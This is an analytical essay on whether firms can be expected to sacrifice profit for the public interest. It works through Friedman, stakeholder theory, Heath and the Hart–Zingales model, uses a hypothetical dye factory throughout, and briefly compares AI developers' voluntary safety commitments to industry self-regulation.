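# Corporate social responsibility: can firms be expected to put the public interest before profit?

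## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Corporate social responsibility is the view that a firm owes society more than lawful profit. The phrase also refers to the conduct itself, such as donations, cleaner factories and safety rules stricter than the law requires. Lawyers, economists and philosophers have argued about it since at least the 1930s, partly because the phrase covers two kinds of conduct with quite different prospects. The following invented example shows the difference.

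A dye factory legally discharges a chemical into a river. The discharge does about $5 million of damage to the farms and towns downstream, and a filter that would stop it costs $2 million. Nobody downstream buys dye, no customer will ever ask about the river, and the regulator plans no rule against the discharge, so if the managers fit the filter, the company will never recover the $2 million. Economists call the damage an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is not included in its price. The dye is cheap partly because people downstream bear some of the cost.

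Fitting the filter under those conditions is profit sacrifice, which means giving up expected long-run profit to benefit others, beyond what the law requires. But if a clothing brand that buys much of the dye would drop a polluting supplier, and its business is worth $3 million in profit, the same filter leaves the river just as clean and the works $1 million better off. This is strategic responsibility, which means conduct that benefits others and also pays the firm, through reputation, staff, customers or lighter regulation. Many real cases combine the two. If the brand's business is worth only $1.5 million, it covers three quarters of the filter's cost, and the works sacrifices the remaining $500,000.

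The word "expected" in the definition means that a sacrifice is judged at the time of the decision. If a firm fits the filter to keep the clothing brand and the brand then goes bankrupt, the firm has made a bad investment, not a sacrifice. An outside observer cannot tell the difference. Managers' own explanations are little help, since they have reason to tell shareholders that the filter pays and to tell the town that it was a gift.

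The dispute worth having is over whether a company should install the filter when it is unprofitable, since hardly anyone objects when it is profitable. The economist Milton Friedman, the best-known critic of corporate social responsibility, held that a company's only duty to society is to make money within the rules, and his defenders readily accept that keeping rivers clean can help it do so. Chicago Booth (2021) reports the view of Steven Kaplan, who teaches at the school, that good environmental conduct can raise a company's value once customers care about it, and that Friedman's position already allows for this.

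"Can firms be expected to fit the filter?" is ambiguous because "expect" can mean demand, as when a teacher expects homework on Monday, or predict, as when a forecaster expects rain. Here it means predict, so "firms can be expected to fit the filter" is a forecast about what ordinary managers with ordinary competitors will do when nobody forces them. "Firms should fit the filter" is a separate claim about what is right. People who call corporate responsibility idealistic seldom deny that the filter would help the river; they usually doubt that managers will pay for it. Someone can consistently think that firms should fit the filter and predict that they won't, and that person has a strong reason to want a law.

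### Four questions

In *Corporate Social Responsibility Through an Economic Lens*, Reinhardt, Stavins and Vietor (2008) split the subject into four questions: may firms sacrifice profit for the public, can they, should they, and do they?

Whether they *may* is a matter of law. A company's shareholders own shares, each of which is a claim on part of whatever remains once the company has paid everyone else. In a large company, shareholders do not run the business but elect directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive and approve the largest decisions. Directors owe a duty of loyalty, which lawyers call a fiduciary duty. According to the view known as shareholder primacy, they should run the company for its shareholders, usually by maximising its value. So the legal question is whether the directors of the dye works would breach their duty by spending $2 million that would otherwise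 have gone to shareholders.

Whether firms *can* put the public interest before profit depends on whether they can survive doing so. A rival upstream without a filter has lower costs and can undercut the works on price. An investor may see that the company would be worth $2 million more under managers who did not care about the river, buy it, and replace the current managers before they buy the filter. Some firms have enough slack to ignore these pressures for years, while others have none.

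Reinhardt and his colleagues use *should* in an economist's sense, to ask whether the sacrifice is a good use of society's resources. The filter passes this test because it costs $2 million and prevents $5 million of damage. A $2 million concert hall that the town values at half a million would fail, even if the managers felt just as virtuous about building it. Philosophers use the word to ask a wider question, which includes whether managers are the right people to make such choices at all.

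*Do* firms sacrifice profit is a question of fact, and the hardest to settle by looking, for the reason that the riverbank makes plain.

An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. A court may allow directors to be generous when they never are. A company with a comfortable monopoly can afford the filter and may still not buy it. The forecast depends mostly on whether firms *can* and *do* put the public interest before profit, provided that the law says they *may*, while most public argument about corporate responsibility is about whether they *should*.

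### The argument since 1931

Two American lawyers began the modern debate. In 1931 Adolf Berle argued that managers hold their powers in trust for the shareholders alone. He wanted to stop managers from taking profits for themselves. New corporation statutes had given managers wide powers, and shareholders struggled to find out what went on inside large companies.

Merrick Dodd shared that aim but rejected the principle. In *For Whom Are Corporate Managers Trustees?*, Dodd (1932) pointed out that English and American law had once treated all business as a public calling, with a duty to give adequate service at reasonable rates, and still treated carriers and innkeepers that way. He thought public opinion was again coming to see the company as having a social service to perform as well as a profit to make. He distinguished this from regulation, since strict rules about fares and wages can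 limit a railroad's methods while its managers still work only for its shareholders. Dodd wanted the purpose itself to change. He looked to managers to change it because he could not imagine absentee owners who had never seen the factory developing a professional conscience about it. He also recognized that serving the public is not always profitable for the company that does it. He granted that high wages and secure jobs tend to raise profits across the economy, because workers buy what companies make, but nobody could show that they always served the shareholders of each company.

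Berle (1932) agreed with Dodd's argument as economics and social theory, and said he had made it himself two years earlier, but objected that it did not describe practice. The men who controlled industry did not then think of themselves as having duties to the community, their lawyers did not advise them that they had any, and no mechanism existed to enforce such duties. If the law weakened their duty to shareholders, he argued, they would answer to nobody and would press their own claims on the company's wealth. He added that shareholders were a large part of the public. Counting families and people with savings in banks and life insurance, he estimated that at least half the population depended on corporate securities. He thought that dropping the duty to shareholders too soon would hand economic power to its present holders with "a pious wish that something nice will come out of it all",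 so he would keep it until someone offered an enforceable scheme of duties to someone else.

Although Berle argued for shareholder primacy, in the same reply he hoped for a time when companies would answer to workers, customers and the community as well as to investors. The two men largely agreed on what firms should do, but disagreed about what anyone could expect of managers whom nobody could compel. That disagreement makes their exchange a better starting point than much that came after it.

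By the 1950s executives were talking like Dodd. Temple Law School's *The Purpose of a Corporation* quotes a president of Standard Oil of New Jersey who said firms needed to keep a fair balance among stockholders, employees, customers and the public. It also quotes a writer in the *Harvard Business Review* who complained in 1959 that open pride in making money had gone out of fashion. The economist Howard Bowen set out a theory of this view in *Social Responsibilities of the Businessman* (1953), which many later scholars treat as the start of the academic field. Bowen held that businessmen should follow policies that are desirable given society's aims and values, though he did not think this would solve every problem.

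Friedman attacked corporate social responsibility in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), and reached a far larger public with *A Friedman doctrine* (1970). There he criticised businessmen who spoke of their "social conscience" and of responsibilities for employment, discrimination and pollution. His central complaint was that managers who act on such talk spend other people's money. In 1984 the philosopher R. Edward Freeman published *Strategic Management: A Stakeholder Approach*, which put the word "stakeholder" into general use. A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in what a firm does, including workers, customers, suppliers, neighbours and shareholders. As his title suggests, Freeman was writing for managers who wanted their companies to succeed, so much of what people take from him is strategic responsibility.

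Two declarations by the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, mark the later swings. Its *Statement on Corporate Governance* (1997) said that directors' paramount duty is to stockholders and that other stakeholders' interests are relevant only "as a derivative" of that duty. It told boards to treat employees, customers and suppliers well, because doing so serves stockholders in the long term. But it rejected balancing one group's interests against another's as unworkable, because a board would have no criterion for deciding between them when they conflict.

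In August 2019 the association replaced this with a statement in which 181 chief executives committed to lead their companies for the benefit of customers, employees, suppliers, communities and shareholders (Business Roundtable, 2019). The new statement superseded all earlier ones. Newspapers and scholars saw it as a large change, and the association encouraged that view. Its later account, *For Long-Term Success, Companies Must Deliver for All Stakeholders*, described the 1997 principles as telling executives to consider only shareholders' interests, which is starker than what the association wrote in 1997.

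The two texts differ less when applied to the dye works. Under the 1997 principles, the directors should not spend money on the filter, because it does nothing for stockholders. Under the 2019 commitments, they should both protect the environment and generate long-term value for shareholders, but there is no rule for when they cannot do both. The preamble in the Business Roundtable's *Purpose of a Corporation* avoids this difficulty by calling the long-term interests of all stakeholders "inseparable". If that were true, profit sacrifice would never arise. The executives also presented the new wording as a more accurate description of what they already did, and Sullivan & Cromwell's *Business Roundtable Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation Proposes New Paradigm* warned clients not to read it as inconsistent with directors' existing fiduciary duties. Researchers have since checked whether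 the signatories behaved differently from other companies. Opinion has also moved again, and Fortune's opinion piece *It Isn't Partisan Politics To Admit That Stakeholder Capitalism Went Too Far* (2026) describes a realignment of American corporate governance back towards the individual shareholder.

The 2019 statement is a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law obliges a firm to make or keep. When firms go further and set rules for themselves, alone or together, that have no legal force, this is usually called industry self-regulation. For example, the dye makers in a valley might all pledge to fit filters by a certain date and publish the results.

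Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have made such promises, and these are much of what restrains them. A developer may have promised to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, or to hold it back if the safeguards are not good enough. If it keeps the promise, it can lose months of revenue and its lead over competitors. If it breaks the promise and something goes wrong, much of the harm may fall on people who are neither its owners nor its customers. The developer is in the same position as the dye works, but with far more money at stake and much less certainty about the damage.

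### Which evidence bears on which question

Moral argument is the natural way to approach what firms *should* do. It can predict how managers will behave only to the extent that they act on moral reasons, and that extent is a question of fact. Statutes and court judgments show what directors *may* do. They are a poor guide to practice, because judges see only the decisions that someone challenged, and no one sues over an option the board never discussed, such as installing a filter.

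Economists use models to study whether firms *can* put the public interest before profit. They make assumptions about competition, what owners want and how easily a company changes hands, then work out when a firm that gives up profit will last. Even if the deduction is valid, the assumptions may fit few real companies.

Experiments avoid the riverbank problem. A researcher can ensure that kindness brings no reward, charge people real money for it, and see who pays. But the sums are small, and a student giving up five dollars in a laboratory is quite different from a board giving up $2 million with its bonuses at stake. Researchers can ask about the larger sum in a survey, but respondents don't give up any money by answering.

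The problem of motive arises again in statistical studies, which cover thousands of actual firms. Suppose that companies with good environmental records earn more. Good conduct may raise profits, or rich companies may be better able to afford it. Even if good conduct does raise profits, the finding supports strategic responsibility and has almost no bearing on the filter that never earns its money back. People who cite such results in favour of corporate responsibility in general should be more careful.

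In case histories, we can sometimes read the memos and learn what managers expected a choice to cost the firm when they made it. This is the closest anyone gets to observing a sacrifice of profit. One well-documented case is enough to prove that firms can put the public interest before profit, but case histories don't show how often firms do so, because writers pick the heroic and disgraceful cases.

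Older voluntary programmes in other industries give the most direct evidence on whether unenforced promises change firms' conduct, provided that someone has compared the firms that joined with similar firms that did not. Even then, the firms that chose to join may have been cleaner or dirtier to begin with. Using the AI companies' own record requires no analogy with another industry, but that record is short and covers a handful of firms, and much of it is what those firms chose to publish.

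## The moral argument over whether firms should serve anything but profit

This argument usually starts from Friedman's 1970 essay, which many of its critics seem to know only by its headline. Elrick and Thies (2018), in *The Social Responsibility of Business*, ran a Google search of academic websites and got 4,980 results for the headline but only 416 for the essay's closing words, which limit the pursuit of profit to "open and free competition without deception or fraud". Headlines are usually quoted more than closing words, but they also found a business ethics textbook that credits the essay with words it does not contain. Some steps in the full argument are moral claims and others are predictions about what would happen to executives who ignored those claims, so an objection to one kind may not apply to the other.

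### Friedman's argument, step by step

Friedman begins by claiming that only people can have responsibilities. He grants that a corporation, as an artificial person, may have artificial responsibilities, but he denies that "business" as a whole has any. So anyone who says that business should clean up rivers must mean that particular people should do it, and in a large company those people are the executives.

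Executives work for the owners, so they should run the company as the owners wish, which generally means making as much money as possible. This is a moral claim about what agents owe the people they act for. Executives also have duties to their families, their consciences and their cities. They may give away their salaries or resign to meet those duties, but they may not use the owners' money.

Friedman argues that "social responsibility", if it is more than rhetoric, must mean acting against the owners' interest. His examples are holding down a price to fight inflation, hiring the long-term unemployed in place of better-qualified workers, and reducing pollution by more than the law requires or the company's interest justifies, as with the filter at the dye works. In each case the money comes from shareholders through lower returns, customers through higher prices or employees through lower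 wages. Any of them could have given their own money to the cause. Executives make a difference only when they spend the money differently from how those people would have spent it, and then they are in effect levying a tax and deciding how to use the proceeds.

Friedman's central moral argument is that taxing and spending belong to government. Legislatures, courts and the separation of powers exist to keep taxes roughly in line with what the public wants. An executive who spends shareholders' money on a social purpose in effect taxes them, and acts as legislator, administrator and judge together, although the shareholders chose him to run a company. Friedman calls this intolerable because he thinks people who do the work of civil servants should be chosen through politics.

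The last two steps are predictions. The first is that executives would not know how to spend the money well, because being good at making and selling a product does not mean knowing whether holding down its price will reduce inflation or just move the spending elsewhere. The second is that they could not keep spending it this way, because shareholders would dismiss them, or new owners would after buying the company at its reduced price, and customers and employees would leave for less scrupulous rivals.

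Friedman qualifies his position more than his reputation suggests. Executives must obey the basic rules of society, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom". Owners may choose a purpose other than profit, as when a group sets up a corporation to run a hospital or a school. He does not object to a proprietor giving up profit in his own business, since the money is his own, or to a company doing profitable good works, such as improving the town where it recruits its staff. He calls it "hypocritical window dressing" to describe such works as social responsibility, but he declines to tell executives to stop. Asking them to give up a profitable pretence for the good of a free society would, he reasons, be asking them to exercise social responsibility.

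The phrase "ethical custom" could undo much of the argument. Friedman never says what it includes, and his closing formula mentions only competition, deception and fraud. If custom in the valley condemns fouling a neighbour's water, his rule already requires the filter, even if the law doesn't. Ketokivi, in *The Misquoted and Misunderstood Milton Friedman*, goes further, arguing that Friedman would have objected even to lawful pollution, because he defined freedom as the absence of coercion and the residents never agreed to give up clean water. That may be a fair account of his wider philosophy, but it is hard to reconcile with the essay, where he lists spending to reduce pollution beyond what the law requires as an example of spending other people's money.

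### Is it a tax?

Thomas Mulligan's *A critique of Milton Friedman's essay* (1986) objected to how Friedman portrayed the executive when he compared social spending to a tax. Friedman imagined a wilful executive who overrides his employers, while Mulligan described one who consults people and builds a consensus about what the company should do. If the shareholders have agreed to the spending, it is hard to say that anyone has taxed them.

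Shaw (1988), in *A reply to Thomas Mulligan's "critique of Milton Friedman's essay"*, answered that even an executive who builds consensus acts against the will of the minority who disagree. He added that a majority of shareholders has no more standing than an executive to settle national questions such as unemployment and pollution, which belong to democratic institutions. Friedman had already objected that campaigners who wanted General Motors' shareholders to impose social duties on the company were trying to make other shareholders contribute against their will.

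The point about minorities depends on whether shareholders could have known about the filter when they bought their shares. Shareholders who lose a vote on a new factory also pay for something they oppose, but nobody calls that a tax, because they bought their shares knowing that the majority would decide such things. Suppose the dye works has a million shares and the board announces the filter without warning. Each share loses about $2 of its value, and selling in protest does not help, because the buyer will pay $2 less. But someone who buys shares in a company that has promised from the start to keep the river clean pays a price that already allows for the cost. The charge of taxation is therefore strong only against a board that surprises its shareholders. Friedman's own exception for owners with other objectives supports the same conclusion.

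He also says that shareholders who care about the river can spend their own dividends on it. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales reply that this works only for a separable harm, one that others could undo as cheaply as the firm could avoid it.

Another objection applies the tax analogy to the costs that firms impose on outsiders. *On the Social Responsibilities of Business* (Liechty, 1985) starts from the fact that firms' decisions about prices, wages, product safety and pollution already affect the community directly. At the dye works, leaving out the filter costs the farms and towns downstream $5 million. They did not consent to this, and they cannot vote out the board. The executives have to place the cost on someone, and if making shareholders pay $2 million without their consent is a tax, making the farms and towns bear $5 million without theirs looks like a larger one.

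A defender of Friedman can answer that the law permits the discharge, so the public has already decided who should bear the damage. That may be a good answer if the public did decide. But it does not support the claim that executives are only agents, because hiring someone to do a thing does not make it permissible. If the owner of the works would wrong his neighbours by ruining their fields, his manager wrongs them too. The manager's promise to look after the shareholders' money is a good reason not to waste it, but the shareholders could not give him a right to ruin the neighbours' fields, because they had no such right themselves.

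Robert Phillips (2003), in *Stakeholder Theory and Organizational Ethics*, argues that the instruction to maximise shareholders' wealth is itself a moral claim, which its supporters defend by appealing either to the benefits to society or to shareholders' property rights. Neither defence works well for the factory on the river. Society as a whole is $3 million worse off without the filter, and owning a factory does not include owning the water below it.

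### Stakeholders, and the manager with too many goals

Stakeholder theory, which holds that managers should serve all of a firm's stakeholders, is the best-known alternative to the view that their only duty is to make a profit for shareholders. *Stakeholder Theory and Value Creation* (2011), a paper from IESE Business School, quotes Freeman's central idea that managers create value by capturing the "jointness" of stakeholders' interests. Freeman says these interests sometimes conflict, but managers must shape them in the same direction over time.

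This is often good advice. A supplier who trusts the dye works will invest in better equipment for it, and both will gain. But the farmers downstream don't trade with the works, so its managers have no shared interest with them to pursue. When John Mackey, co-founder of the grocery chain Whole Foods Market, argued in *Reason* magazine in 2005 that a company should create value for all its constituencies, Friedman replied that their differences were "for the most part rhetorical", pointing out that what the chain spent on other groups helped its own profits. Elrick and Thies take the exchange as proof that Friedman embraced stakeholder theory. But he embraced only the part that raises profits, which is strategic responsibility, and still objected to the unprofitable filter.

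In 1995, Thomas Donaldson and Lee Preston separated three claims that stakeholder theorists had been mixing together. The descriptive claim is that firms do manage for several groups, the instrumental claim is that doing so helps them succeed, and the normative claim is that they ought to do it. Donaldson and Preston treated the normative claim as the core of the theory. Only that claim could oblige the works to buy a filter at a loss. *Triadic Stakeholder Theory Revisited* objects that their normative thesis is not morally substantial. The objection has some merit, because hardly anyone would deny that the farmers' interests count, and a manager learns little from this without knowing how much they count against the shareholders'.

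The economist Michael Jensen based his reply on that gap. In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (*Business Ethics Quarterly*, 2002), he accepted much of the structure of stakeholder theory but made the long-run value of the firm the criterion for every trade-off between groups. He called this enlightened value maximization. Without such a criterion, he argued, a manager with many goals is accountable for none of them. Suppose profits at the dye works fall by $2 million. The manager can say the money went to the environment, wages, or keeping prices low for loyal customers. Any of these explanations could be true, or could hide incompetence. Berle in 1932 and the Business Roundtable in 1997 had made much the same objection.

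Against a general duty to balance everyone's interests, this seems to me to be a strong argument.

Jensen's argument is much weaker against a specific duty. "Make as much money as you can, but discharge no more than this amount" leaves the manager with one goal and a limit that anyone can check by sampling the water. Firms already work within many such limits, since most regulation takes this form. Jensen shows that managers need a clear standard, but not that the standard must be the value of the firm. That value does not reflect damage to a river unless someone makes the company pay for it.

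### Heath's market failures approach

The philosopher Joseph Heath starts by asking why anyone allows firms to pursue profit so single-mindedly. *The Corporation's Place in Society* (Rauterberg, 2016), a review of Heath's book *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), sets out his reasoning. Economists favour the pursuit of profit because, under the right conditions, competition between profit-seeking firms leads to an efficient use of resources, in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Few of them think that shareholders' interests have special value.

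Heath describes the market as a staged competition, and the ban on price-fixing shows how deliberate the staging is. Everyday morality encourages people to cooperate, yet managers who agree with their rivals to charge the same price can go to prison. The firms would all do better if they kept prices high together, and the public benefits because the law forbids it. A trial works similarly, since having each lawyer argue only one side makes the court more likely to reach a just result.

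On this view, firms may pursue profit only as long as doing so produces the good effects that justify it. Market failures are conditions under which markets do not produce efficient results, such as externalities, monopoly power, and buyers who know much less than sellers. Heath argues that managers must not exploit these failures. They may use only the profitable strategies that would be permissible under perfect competition, so they should not pollute beyond what is socially desirable, deceive customers about quality, seek monopolies, or put up barriers to new competitors. Where the law leaves a gap, they should respect the spirit of the competition. Within these limits, they should pursue profit as vigorously as Friedman recommends.

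Under Heath's rule, the dye works must fit the filter because the $2 million it saves by going without one comes from an externality, but it has no duty to build the town a concert hall. The rule avoids much of what Friedman objected to, which was managers spending shareholders' money on causes the managers had chosen. Managers who stop exploiting a market failure are giving up money that the firm had no justification for making.

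The problem of knowledge is also smaller when a firm cleans up its own pollution. Ketokivi illustrates the problem with a global corporation that pays for children's wards in hospitals. He asks why it should choose hospitals, and which ones, when children in Nigeria and Sudan may need help more. The dye works has no such choice to make, because the river it should clean is the one it pollutes. Its managers also know more than anyone about its discharge and the price of a filter, whereas they have no special knowledge of inflation. They may still misjudge the damage. If honest estimates run from $1 million to $8 million, they cannot be sure that a $2 million filter is worth buying.

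Efficiency can be defined strictly or loosely. Under the strict definition, a change must be a Pareto improvement, which makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The filter fails that test because the shareholders lose $2 million. It passes the looser test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The towns could pay for the filter and still be $3 million better off. Heath likes efficiency as a standard because everyone is supposed to gain, so nobody has a reason to oppose it, but the shareholders of a firm that has been polluting for years have one.

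Rauterberg finds it hard to disagree with Heath's correction of the shareholder view, but thinks it asks far more of managers than Heath realises and calls its demands "plainly utopian". Market failures are common. For example, the only shop in a village has some monopoly power. Under Heath's rule it should presumably charge what it would charge if it had ten competitors, but its owner has no way of knowing that price.

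Endörfer and Larue (2022), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, argue that this difficulty creates a dilemma. Acting as though markets were perfect would require information that no manager has, but Heath's fallback, which requires managers only to make deals that benefit both sides, sets too low a standard.

Endörfer and Larue also argue that Heath's approach permits terrible harm even in a perfect market. In their example, Ann grows red apples and Bob grows blue ones. Red apples go out of fashion, and Ann, who has no savings, starves. The market is efficient both before and after the change, so nobody has exploited a market failure. Heath answers that the benefits of competition as a whole outweigh the harm to those who lose. Endörfer and Larue reply that this particular change produced no extra benefit to offset Ann's death. This reply is less convincing than their dilemma, because Heath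 is defending a system, and a system can be worth having even if some of its results bring no gain. Ann's case seems to support public relief more than it supports requiring Bob to stop selling apples.

Their own proposal, which is closer to ordinary morality, is that managers should make deals that benefit both sides, should not discriminate, and should not exploit market failures that foreseeably cause significant harm. A manager can apply these rules without imagining a perfect market. The dye works would clearly break the last rule if its chemical made people ill.

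### When firms help to write the rules

Friedman expected readers to complain that politics is too slow for urgent problems. He answered that people who say this have failed to persuade a majority and want to get their way undemocratically. A free society makes it hard for good people to do good, but he thought this a small drawback compared with the benefit of making it hard for evil people to do evil. A board that campaigns against pollution without a public vote could use the same money, with no more votes behind it, to campaign for something that supporters of the first campaign detest.

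However, a law may be missing for reasons other than a lost vote. The legislature may never have heard of the chemical, the towns downstream may lie across a border and have no say, or the company may have prevented the law. Suppose the regulator proposes to require filters, and the dye works spends $300,000 on lobbyists who defeat the proposal. Friedman's argument about what agents owe their employers supports this spending, because it saves the shareholders $1.7 million. But his argument from democracy counts against it. He objected that socially responsible executives take public decisions nobody elected them to take, and here unelected managers have used company money to influence public policy.

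His defenders can rightly say that lobbyists only make a case and that elected politicians still decide. Farmers may lobby too, but their loss is spread over thousands of households, none of which has much reason to hire a lobbyist, while the whole saving goes to one company that does. When the company says its discharge is within the rules, it is relying on a rule it helped to choose.

Friedman's closing formula rules out some of this conduct. A company that asks the government to shut out its competitors is not competing openly, and one that hides its test results from the regulator is practising deception. Friedman also disliked businessmen's involvement in politics, and in the essay he criticises them for demanding wage and price controls. But a truthful campaign against the filter rule breaks neither of his conditions. Objecting to such a campaign requires a principle more like Heath's,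 that firms should not bring about or exploit a market failure. Rauterberg calls it an illusion to believe that managers have no duty to act when the government has failed to correct a market failure.

At the least, a firm that defends its conduct by pointing to the law should not obstruct lawmakers. Friedman's followers could accept this on democratic grounds alone. A company that lets the filter rule pass would still lose the $2 million, just as it would if it acted voluntarily.

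### Where the facts decide

Moral argument can settle a few things about the dye works without evidence about how firms behave. The discharge is not right merely because it is legal and profitable. Shareholders who bought into a company knowing that it puts the river before profit cannot fairly complain when it does. If managers have a duty to weigh everyone's interests but are not told how, they have very little guidance and no one else can check on them.

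Friedman's predictions are hard to reconcile with his moral alarm. If shareholders and customers punish every sacrifice of profit, no executive can behave like an unelected civil servant for long. The danger exists only where executives have money to spare and nobody stops them from spending it. Elrick and Thies think large American companies were in this position in 1970, when they faced little competition, and that global competition has since forced companies to watch their costs more closely. Rauterberg, who would like firms to aspire to more than profit, also believes that the market now punishes ethical conduct that reduces profit. He concludes that a demanding business ethic cannot last under present institutions.

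The defence of Friedman and the sympathetic review of Heath predict much the same outcome for the filter but disagree about whether to regret it. Mejia and Mass explain that Heath's later book, *Ethics for Capitalists* (2023), extends his approach from managers to everyone who takes part in a capitalist economy. That would include the shareholders who might dismiss the managers and the customers who might leave for a cheaper dye. Whether such people would punish a firm for fitting the filter depends on what they want, how much they know, and how easily someone who cares only about profit can buy the company.

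## Economic models of when a firm gives up profit

When a dye works spends $2 million on a filter in the public interest, someone has to supply the money. Economists who model responsible conduct ask who pays for it and what would make them stop. *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2009) describes three possible payers: managers who expect to earn the money back later, stakeholders who want the firm to do good on their behalf, and insiders who spend the company's money on causes they like.

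### Who pays, and when they stop

In the long-term account, a firm behaves responsibly because doing so raises its profit over time. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's results may break an informal agreement with suppliers or cut spending on pollution control, leaving the company to face lawsuits, boycotts and clean-up costs after the manager has left. Shareholders and outsiders both lose, so a manager who looks further ahead helps both. Bénabou and Tirole also include more strategic behaviour, such as pleasing the public to keep regulators away or supporting labour rules that will hurt a competitor more, but they think it is much less clear that this benefits society.

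Bénabou and Tirole call their second account delegated philanthropy. Customers, employees or investors want the firm to do some good on their behalf, and they pay for it through higher prices, lower wages or lower returns. Coffee drinkers could send money to plantation workers themselves, but they would have to find the workers and arrange the transfers, while the coffee company already does business with the plantations. With pollution, people may have to rely on the firm, since only the polluter can refrain from polluting.

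Philanthropy by a firm's insiders does not depend on such demand. Bénabou and Tirole give the example of the conglomerate Tyco, which between 1992 and 2002 gave $35 million to charities chosen by its chief executive, Dennis Kozlowski. It also gave $4.5 million for travelling shows by a museum where he was a board member.

While the conduct is profitable, an outsider may be unable to tell which of these accounts explains it. A company may appoint a sustainability officer to warn it of future liabilities, to satisfy its customers, or because its chief executive cares about forests. The differences appear when the conduct stops being profitable. Patient profit-seekers drop it once they no longer expect a long-run return. Delegated philanthropy lasts as long as enough stakeholders keep paying for it, and each is tempted to leave that to the others. A household may be willing to pay 5 percent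 more for carbon-free electricity, but it benefits from its neighbours' payments even if it pays nothing extra itself. Bénabou and Tirole mention polls in which 65 percent of French people opposed a modest carbon tax, two years after a presidential campaign in which the public and all the candidates had embraced it.

Insiders can keep giving without any return only if shareholders who want the highest return cannot easily remove them. But this freedom makes investors slower to put money into the firm, because its managers have other goals.

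At the dye works, the filter will not raise later profits, and no customer asks about the river. The only people who might pay for it are insiders with money to spare, who may prefer to fund a museum, and shareholders willing to earn less. Shareholders matter most here because they own the company, and Friedman himself allowed owners to choose a purpose other than profit.

### How much an owner has to care

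In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) build a model in which many investors are prosocial, meaning willing to give something up to benefit others. People who buy electric cars and free-range chicken presumably still care about the environment and animal welfare when they buy shares.

In the model, a company chooses between a clean and a dirty way of producing. The dirty way earns more but damages people elsewhere. An owner who feels responsible for the choice gives weight λ (lambda) to social surplus, which is profit minus damage, and the remaining weight, 1 − λ, to profit alone. Someone with a λ of 0 cares only about money, and someone with a λ of 1 counts a dollar of damage to strangers as heavily as a dollar of profit. Adding the two parts together, the dirty choice is worth its profit minus λ times the damage, while the clean choice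 is worth its profit. So the owner chooses clean when

λ > (dirty profit − clean profit) / damage.

Suppose the dirty process earns $120 million and does $50 million of damage, while the clean one earns $100 million and does none. An owner with a λ of 0.3 values the dirty process at $105 million (120 − 15) and chooses it, while an owner with a λ of 0.5 values it at $95 million and chooses the clean one. The threshold is 0.4, which is the $20 million of profit given up divided by the $50 million of damage avoided. The filter at the dye works has the same threshold, because it costs $2 million and prevents $5 million of damage. If business from a clothing brand covers $1.5 million of that cost, the threshold falls to 0.1, so recovering part of the cost can persuade owners who care only a little about the damage.

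Now suppose the clean process earns only $70 million. The owner would give up $50 million to prevent $50 million of damage, so the threshold is 1, and no one's λ exceeds 1. Hart and Zingales treat this as Friedman's case of a company that gives to charity, because its shareholders could do as much good with the $50 million themselves. They accept Friedman's conclusion for separable harms like this one, but not for Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines like those used in mass killings. Shareholders who gave their share of the profit to gun-control groups might achieve less than Walmart would by not selling the magazines.

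The size of a shareholding does not affect the threshold, because Hart and Zingales assume that an investor with 1 percent of the shares feels responsible for 1 percent of the damage, just as she receives 1 percent of the profit. Without this assumption, someone with a single share would weigh a few cents of lost profit against $50 million of damage, and would vote for the clean process with almost any λ above zero.

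### Why shareholders who care still sell

Many people who would vote against selling guns own shares in gun companies, and paid full price for them. To account for this, Hart and Zingales assume that investors care about damage only when they feel responsible for the decision that causes it. Once the decision is made, the damage does not reduce their enjoyment of the dividends, and having prevented it gives them no satisfaction. This assumption leads to what Hart and Zingales call amoral drift.

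Suppose every shareholder in the company with profits of $120 million and $100 million has a λ of 0.6. They would all vote for the clean process, so the market values the company at $100 million. A bidder with a λ of 0 offers to buy any shares at a price that values the company at $110 million, and says that if he gets a majority, he will force out the remaining shareholders at a price that values it at $105 million.

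A small shareholder knows that her few shares will almost certainly not decide whether the bid succeeds, so she hardly feels responsible for the river. If she expects the bid to fail, she does best to sell at 110 and buy her shares back at 100. If she expects it to succeed, selling at 110 is better than being forced out at 105. She therefore sells in either case, and so do the other shareholders, who reason the same way. The bidder gets the company for 110, switches to the dirty process and makes a profit of 10, although every shareholder would have voted against him.

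Buying a dirty company to clean it up, by contrast, loses money. The investor has to pay at least 120, since the shareholders know what the company earns, and then owns a company worth 100. She loses at least 20 and the benefit goes to strangers, so she would rather someone else did it. Hart and Zingales conclude that without restrictions on takeovers, publicly traded companies tend to become indifferent to the harm they do, and give it much less weight than privately held companies do.

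They add that such an unrestricted takeover market no longer exists in the United States. Court decisions in Delaware have made it very hard to force out the remaining shareholders at a much lower price. Companies also have poison pills, defences against hostile bids that in effect make a bidder win a vote first. Shareholders who care about the river can then vote against the bidder. Activist hedge funds, which buy a small stake and campaign to change the company, need other shareholders' votes too.

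Hart and Zingales think that boards and fund managers are wrong to believe they have a legal duty to maximise share value, and that this belief is the main reason some drift remains. The belief matters more than it did in 1970, when households held 80 percent of publicly traded shares. By Hart and Zingales's figures, households now hold 27 percent and institutions 60 percent, so most votes belong to fund managers who may never have asked their clients what they want. Hart and Zingales propose that companies put such questions to a shareholder vote. The clean process then wins whenever the median shareholder's λ is above the threshold, and the result is no longer biased towards the dirty process.

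### Objections to the model

Jensen's complaint about managers with many goals applies here too, because a board that may pursue ethical aims can use them to disguise its own. Hart and Zingales reply that the board need not guess what shareholders want, since it can poll them cheaply. Polling works for a clear question, such as whether to sell a certain kind of magazine, but less well for the thousands of small decisions that determine how clean a factory is. Hart and Zingales also admit that if shareholders' social views differ enough, voting may not produce a coherent policy, and maximising market value could then be the best practical rule.

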